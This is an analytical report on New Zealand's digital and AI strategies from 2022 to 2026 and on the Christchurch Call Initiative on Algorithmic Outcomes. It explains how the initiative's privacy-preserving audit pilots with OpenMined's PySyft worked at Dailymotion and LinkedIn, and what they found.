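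Clark did not really dispute the point, and his interview with Moore was headlined *Digital strategy not about new ideas but 'aligning visions'*. At the launch, he described the strategy as "an overarching framework" (Scoop, *New Strategy Marks Next Step In NZ's Digital Journey*). He had argued for one in more detail to Cabinet. Four agencies served his portfolio, each with its own priorities, and they had no formal way to settle an issue that belonged to none of them. Before the pandemic, 34 OECD countries already had a national digital strategy. He also told Cabinet that some of the priorities would need "significant new investment", and pointed out that Australia had committed A$1.2 billion to its equivalent in a single budget.

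A framework without new funding can still be useful if it gets agencies to work together, so the fairest way to judge this one is by whether it does.

### Eleven months of coordination

Clark addressed the coordination problem with the Digital Executive Board, made up of chief executives and senior officials from the four agencies. It began work in August 2022 as the "single point of accountability" for the strategy. Clark had told Cabinet that the existing informal arrangements would not provide enough accountability.

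In July 2023 Cabinet moved responsibility for the strategy from the Digital Executive Board to what the board called "a more informal grouping of relevant chief executives". The board continued, with a new job modernising public services. In its annual report it claimed one concrete benefit, that the minister could see all the agencies' budget bids in a single list and rank them. It also reported progress on several flagships, including a plan for the digital technology industry and a rural connectivity strategy. It gave no figures for any of the nine measures of success.

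Digital inclusion did worse. When the strategy came out, about one in five New Zealanders could not or did not want to use the internet. Connolly-Stone wondered whether Clark could deliver the promised plan to get everyone online. In March 2023 the lead agency ended its inclusion programme because it had "no sustainable funding", according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Stocktake*.

The first action plan seems to have been the only one. Its refresh was due around the October 2023 election, and the new government's two main Cabinet papers on AI do not mention the Digital Strategy.

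### The Digital Council and the Centre for Data Ethics

In the strategy, the government also promised to keep taking "robust independent advice", including from the Digital Council for Aotearoa, a panel of outside experts that advised ministers on the social effects of technology. Wright (2020), in *New Digital Council takes on abandoned CTO role*, traced the council to the government's failed attempt to appoint a chief technology officer. The council's research on automated decisions gave the strategy one of its better points, that people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, for instance because it is marketed well.

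Clark closed the council three months after the launch, and it met for the last time on 15 December 2022. In Inside Government's *Digital Council to be shut down*, he said that the council had helped to shape the strategy and that, with the strategy delivered, it "feels like an appropriate time" to disestablish the council. This reasoning is odd because the strategy was supposed to evolve for ten years. The Digital Executive Board was meant to have its own independent adviser, but nobody was ever appointed.

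Clark said that a data ethics centre would open in the new year, overseen by its own council. *Establishment of the Interim Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (Office of the Minister of Statistics, 2023) took the proposal to Cabinet in July 2023. That April, more than 70 people from industry, universities, government, Māori data groups and non-governmental organisations had attended workshops on the centre, and they broadly agreed that it should advise and coordinate. The minister proposed an interim unit of four people inside Stats NZ, paid for from the agency's existing budget. The unit would be able to issue guidance to agencies but not set or enforce rules. After a year it would become a permanent centre with a wider mandate, and the minister would report back in July 2024.

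The interim centre opened in late 2023, ahead of the roadmap's 2025 date. It is the only AI item in the action plan that was clearly carried out, though "Innovation" had replaced "AI" in its name. There is less evidence of the larger version. The centre has since dropped "interim" from its name, but the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *About the Centre* still describes "a small team" under the Government Chief Data Steward, the official who leads on government data. Stats NZ had described the interim centre the same way. No outcome of the July 2024 report has been found. In July 2026, the newsletter of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2026) carried articles on disability data and on AI in Pacific statistics offices.

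### A different government writes the AI strategy

Labour started work on AI policy before it lost office. On 24 July 2023, ministers told officials to report on a cross-agency work programme by early 2024, according to New Zealand Cabinet's *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Update* (2023). The government changed before the report was due.

Judith Collins, the new minister for science and technology, put her own approach to AI before Cabinet in June 2024 and published the paper on 25 July. She argued in the paper, *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that businesses were slow to adopt AI partly because they did not know what rules were coming. She therefore proposed that the government declare its support for AI and promise "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based" regulation. It would intervene only "to unlock innovation or address acute risks", and would use existing laws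 in preference to a standalone AI Act. Cabinet agreed to her proposals, which came with no new funding.

Collins's promise would help businesses if their uncertainty came from fear of strict new rules, but much of her evidence fits a different explanation. In one survey she cited, 78% of small businesses worried that AI was developing and spreading faster than regulation. Buddle Findlay's *Regulatory Update Cabinet Paper On Strategic Approach To Work On AI* pointed out that the Cabinet paper did not explain how the government would win over people with that worry. The Privacy Commissioner, whose comments are in the Cabinet paper, agreed that New Zealand did not yet need an AI law. But he thought the urgent problem was that organisations did not know how existing laws applied, and that the work programme would take too long to clarify this.

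The national AI strategy followed on 8 July 2025, under Collins's successor, Shane Reti. His Cabinet paper, *Going for Growth* (Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), openly states the motive. New Zealand was the only OECD country without an AI strategy, and it ranked 40th of 188 countries on one index of AI readiness and 35th of 36 on another. Many such indices give credit for having a strategy. Reti wrote that separate guidance for businesses would be "as practically important as the strategy is symbolically important".

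The AI strategy commits the government to five things:

- rules no more restrictive than those of comparable OECD countries
- work with other countries on global rules
- guidance on how the law applies to AI, with amendments where AI and existing law clash
- support for AI innovation and investment, partly through a new technology institute
- more AI skills, including through science and technology education

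MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary, gives the expected benefit as $76 billion added to GDP by 2038. The Cabinet paper cites a nearly identical figure for generative AI alone, from a report by Accenture and Microsoft, which both sell AI services. Again, there was no new funding for the strategy itself. Many of the groups MBIE consulted had asked for investment in national infrastructure and for more direct intervention.

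### Regulation in 2022 and 2025

The two governments differed less on regulation than their language suggests. Clark relied on the Privacy Act, other general statutes and voluntary frameworks such as the Charter, and did not propose an AI law. Reti kept the general statutes, added voluntary guidance and ruled out a standalone AI law for the time being.

They differed more over what might justify new rules. Clark (2022), in *Introducing a Digital Strategy for Aotearoa*, put trust and inclusion "on an equal footing" with growth. In his strategy, he listed filling gaps in the rules as work to be done and accepted that the government might have to closely regulate or avoid some technologies that could grow the economy. Reti's commitment instead limits regulation. How strict that limit is depends on which countries count as comparable, since many OECD members are also in the European Union and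 subject to its AI Act.

The Privacy Commissioner objected again in 2025. He wrote that the strategy covered the benefits of AI well but missed the chance to consider the risks, and that he had not yet seen any analysis of where existing law fell short. Like the government, he still did not want an AI law, and he suggested updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step. That agreement makes his criticism more damaging than the complaint in RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025) that the document was "worryingly light" on ethics.

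The Treaty of Waitangi also lost prominence. Clark's strategy treats it as central to all three themes. Wilson (2025), in *New Zealand's AI strategy to drive economic growth*, reported concern that the new strategy did not mention it. Reti's Cabinet paper does not mention the Treaty.

The changes in 2026 were mostly in who did the work. *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) reports, based on ministry documents, that in March MBIE, which had written the national strategy, abandoned an AI policy it was drafting for its own staff. Staff had raised concerns about governance, risk assessment and Māori data sovereignty, and nobody told them the work had stopped. The same month, the ministry received a recommendation to use AI "across all common processes". On 1 April the Government Chief Digital Officer's functions moved from Internal Affairs to the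 new Government Digital Delivery Agency, inside the Public Service Commission.

The light-touch approach was still National's policy in September, when Labour campaigned against it. The New Zealand Labour Party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026) promised clear standards for decisions that affect people's lives, and an Office of AI to coordinate the agencies under one accountable senior minister. Clark had wanted the Digital Executive Board to do much the same job.

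## The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes

Six days after Clark released the digital strategy, Jacinda Ardern launched the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes in New York. It aimed to let independent researchers study social media companies' algorithms, which the Algorithm Charter does not cover.

### The question the Christchurch Call left open

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people and injured dozens more at two mosques in Christchurch, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Two months later Ardern and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its members also promised to examine whether algorithms drive people towards such content. The main concern was recommender algorithms, which choose the posts, videos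 or articles a platform shows each user. Three years later Ardern told her Cabinet colleagues that the question was still open, with a "dearth of independent research" on it, according to *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2022).

Outsiders could not do the research because platforms guard their users' data and their own commercial secrets. A company can change its recommender for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else, while an academic without access can do little more than record what the platform shows to some volunteers or test accounts. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a paper from the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), concluded that the best methods were the ones companies use internally. GPAI's researchers proposed using these methods to answer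 questions in the public interest, and spent a year discussing a pilot with companies and governments. Ardern's initiative grew out of those talks, though the pilot it ran was more limited than an experiment on users.

### Partners and money

The partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source privacy software. The initiative would cost about US$1.5 million over nine months, according to the launch statement, which Hearn (2022) reposted for the American Chamber of Commerce in New Zealand in *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes*. Some New Zealand coverage did not specify that the figure was in US dollars.

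New Zealand contributed NZ$917,000, about US$540,000 at the time, from a fund that the prime minister can spend at her discretion. Cabinet confirmed the money the day before the launch. Microsoft pledged $500,000, presumably in US dollars, in *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022). That leaves roughly US$460,000 of the total unaccounted for. The Cabinet paper describes the American government and Twitter as joint funders too, but the launch statement mentions no money from either, and RNZ's *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022) names only New Zealand and Microsoft. The rest may have been the value of staff time, but the partners do not seem to have published a breakdown.

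Under the plan, OpenMined would build the software, test it on synthetic (made-up) data, and then let trusted partners try it on real data. Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, which had published a paper on algorithmic amplification in 2021, was to provide the real test. Outside researchers would use the software to check whether they got the same results as the paper. This was a good test because outsiders usually can't check a company's research on its own product. If the pilot worked, later phases would add more platforms and build a version that many researchers could use routinely.

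### How a researcher studies data without seeing it

OpenMined's program, PySyft, combines several privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods that let someone compute results from data without seeing the underlying records. OpenMined describes how it works in a case study that the British government hosts under the title *OpenMined*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video platform recommends violent videos more often than others:

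1. The platform sets up a PySyft server within its own cloud systems and loads the relevant records, such as a log of which videos it recommended.
2. The researcher receives mock data, a table with the same columns as the real one but invented entries, and uses it to write and test a program.
3. The researcher sends the program to the server, with an explanation of the question.
4. Someone at the platform reads the request and approves or refuses it.
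5. If the platform approves, the server runs the program on the real records, which never leave the platform's systems.
6. The researcher gets back the result, for instance an average or a table of totals, with some random noise added.

The noise is needed because exact totals can reveal whether a particular person is in a group. A researcher could count a group of users, count it again without that person, and compare the totals. Differential privacy prevents this by requiring that removing any one person's records change the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and the standard method produces an average error of about 10 for a simple count in which each person appears at most once. Each query uses up part of a "privacy budget" set by the platform, so a researcher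 with many questions has to accept noisier answers or ask fewer questions.

An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 users, but it makes a count of 12 useless. This is a problem for research on extremism, which often focuses on small groups. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Written evidence* (2023) similarly cited researchers' concerns that privacy-enhancing technologies in general can distort statistical inferences and increase disparities in outcomes for racial minorities.

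The launch plan also included secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. In a hypothetical example, 1,200 of Platform A's users and 800 of Platform B's watched a certain extremist video. The platforms agree on a secret random number, 5,417. Platform A adds it to its count and sends the researcher 6,617, while Platform B subtracts it and sends −4,617. When the researcher adds the two figures, the random number cancels out, leaving the total of 2,000.

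The researcher never learns either platform's count, and no user's records leave either company. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that the disguised figures reveal nothing about the true ones. Even this simple case has two weaknesses. If the researcher publishes the total, each platform can subtract its own count to find the other's, so the method protects participants better when there are at least three. Anyone who watched the video on both platforms is also counted twice, unless the platforms run a further procedure to match their users.

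### What the software cannot do

PySyft does not give anyone a right to data. Rawhiti-Connell, a journalist at The Spinoff, wrote at the launch that it was unclear whether the research would need permission from platforms that had not joined. The research does need their permission, because a platform has to install the server, load the data and approve each program. Beers and Toner (2025), two Georgetown University researchers, point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that in every deployment so far, platforms could refuse any question. They suggest laws requiring companies to cooperate with important research.

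A platform could also load incomplete data, and the researcher would have no way to tell. Beers and Toner write that future versions could include checks that a company has not deleted logs or substituted a different model for the one under study. In the first phase, researchers had to trust the company on both points.

Recommendation logs are also limited because they record only what the platform showed people, and better software would not fix this. To find out whether the recommendations changed anyone's beliefs, a researcher would need to follow users over time or compare groups that saw different recommendations, as GPAI envisioned.

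### The missing platforms

Most criticism at the launch was about who had not joined. Google, which owns YouTube, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Meta, which owns Facebook, were all absent, even though the attacker had livestreamed on Facebook. Ardern answered that once the system existed, it "could be used across multiple platforms" (quoted in Rawhiti-Connell, *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*). That was true of the software, but it gave no reason why the companies would agree to use it. RNZ's *Christchurch Call pushes against the algorithms* (2022) added that Telegram and Rumble, which it considered among the most likely hosts of radicalising misinformation, had never been part of the plan.

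Evan Henshaw-Plath, who worked at the company that became Twitter, told RNZ that only regulation would change the platforms' behaviour. Ardern thought it was hard for governments to regulate "something that is so poorly understood". Her position was reasonable, but it gave the companies with the most to fear from regulation a reason to stay out of the research.

Campbell (2022), in *Gordon Campbell on how the Christchurch Call serves Big Tech*, had the opposite worry, that the research would help the companies. They could apply to advertising what they learned about drawing people into extremist content, or cite favourable findings in court. Google was then defending a case in the US Supreme Court over its algorithms' alleged role in radicalising terrorists. The court disposed of that case in May 2023, months before the first phase of the research ended. That phase produced nothing about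 radicalisation that a company could have used.

### Twitter changes hands

Elon Musk bought Twitter about five weeks after the launch. He soon dismissed Vijaya Gadde, the executive who had spoken for Twitter in the launch statement, and the ethics team that was supposed to provide the test. Luczak-Roesch (2022), an information systems academic at Victoria University of Wellington, wrote in *What does Elon Musk’s Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?* that the entire team New Zealand had planned to work with was gone, and he doubted the project would go ahead. He thought the government had been badly advised to rely on large technology companies for something so important, since a new owner could change everything.

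In December Macron met Musk and announced that Twitter would stay in the Christchurch Call. Paul Ash, who ran the Call for New Zealand, confirmed this to the NZ Herald. But staying only required Twitter to keep the Call's general commitments. OpenMined does not list Twitter among the platforms where it deployed the software. Beers and Toner mention a collaboration with Twitter, perhaps meaning the early work, but describe no findings from it.

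Luczak-Roesch was right about Twitter and too pessimistic about the project, which found other platforms.

### What the first phase found

The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, after almost 14 months instead of the planned nine. OpenMined had deployed PySyft at two companies, the French video site Dailymotion and the professional network LinkedIn, and four outside researchers had run queries. LinkedIn is an unlikely place to find violent extremism, and its owner, Microsoft, was one of the project's funders.

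At Dailymotion, the researchers compared how suggestive each video was, presumably sexually, with how strongly the algorithm recommended it, and found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. According to OpenDP, the project that developed the differential privacy software, LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows of data on public posts, with each row recording the top post in a user's feed during one session. The researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributed job advertisements across industries. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, a summary of the technical report, adds that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of recommendations, and that LinkedIn spread its content more evenly.

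These are real results from data that outsiders could not normally study. But none of the findings in these accounts is about extremist content or shows whether recommendations radicalise people. The 75% figure is hard to interpret because a few videos would probably attract most of a site's views even without a recommender. The comparison between a video site and a professional network is harder still to learn from.

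The phase also does not seem to have included the joint calculations that were one of the main attractions at the launch. OpenMined reports a comparison between the two platforms, which needs only separate results from each, and lists the spread of content between platforms as a subject to study next.

### How far to trust the claims of success

The *OpenMined* case study concludes from the pilot that privacy, security and intellectual property were "no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". Two willing companies and four researchers are not enough to establish that. The case study also concedes that nobody could yet run a pilot on private data without OpenMined's help.

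The researchers came from outside the platforms, but they may not have been fully independent of OpenMined. OpenMined's summary credits the technical report to four people, probably the same four who ran the queries. Two of them, Jack Bandy and Dave Buckley, are also listed as co-authors on OpenMined's own technical articles. This does not make the findings wrong, but it makes the pilot weaker evidence that an unconnected researcher could get an answer to an unwelcome question.

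Beers and Toner wrote the main outside assessment, which is favourable. They call the project the first use of an integrated tool of this kind for external research on social media, and argue that it spared the researchers and Dailymotion an extensive legal review. They also describe the Dailymotion test as OpenMined's simplest setup. They relied heavily on publications by OpenMined and the Christchurch Call, and did not test the software themselves. The article is therefore good evidence that informed outsiders found the approach promising, but adds little evidence that it works at scale.

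### From government project to foundation

As the first phase ended, the Call's leaders met in Paris and announced US$1.3 million in new funding, along with technical support, to turn the initiative into a global research network. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call. Meta and Google sent nobody to the meeting, and Macron told the BBC that "they don't want to play anymore" (Witton, 2023, *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows*).

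In May 2024 Macron and New Zealand's new prime minister, Christopher Luxon, moved the Call out of government and into a charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation. The *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* said that New Zealand taxpayers would stop funding the Call on 30 June. According to CADE's *New Zealand transforms Christchurch Call into tech-supported NGO*, the foundation would rely on contributions from companies such as Microsoft and Meta, which had stayed out of the Call's research on algorithms. New Zealand's Charities Register shows that the foundation received NZ$3.7 million and spent NZ$2.3 million in the year to March 2025.

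OpenMined presented the algorithms project at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still described the global network as something participants "would like" to build. OpenMined had meanwhile used related technology in a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The trial showed that the institute could run an evaluation without seeing the model or showing Anthropic its test questions, though both the model and the questions were public stand-ins.

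The foundation's newer grants are mostly for other work. Canada agreed in October 2025 to provide C$1.37 million until March 2028. Public Safety Canada's *Supporting the Christchurch Call community to eliminate TVEC online* lists three strands, none of which is the algorithms initiative: measures against extremist content in new technology sectors, open-source safety tools for smaller platforms, and wider adoption of both. A two-year grant of March 2026, described in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*, is closer to the initiative because it supports an organisation that "develops tools to counter algorithmic radicalization". There appear to be no published results from a second phase, and no sign that Meta, Google or TikTok has given researchers access through OpenMined's software.
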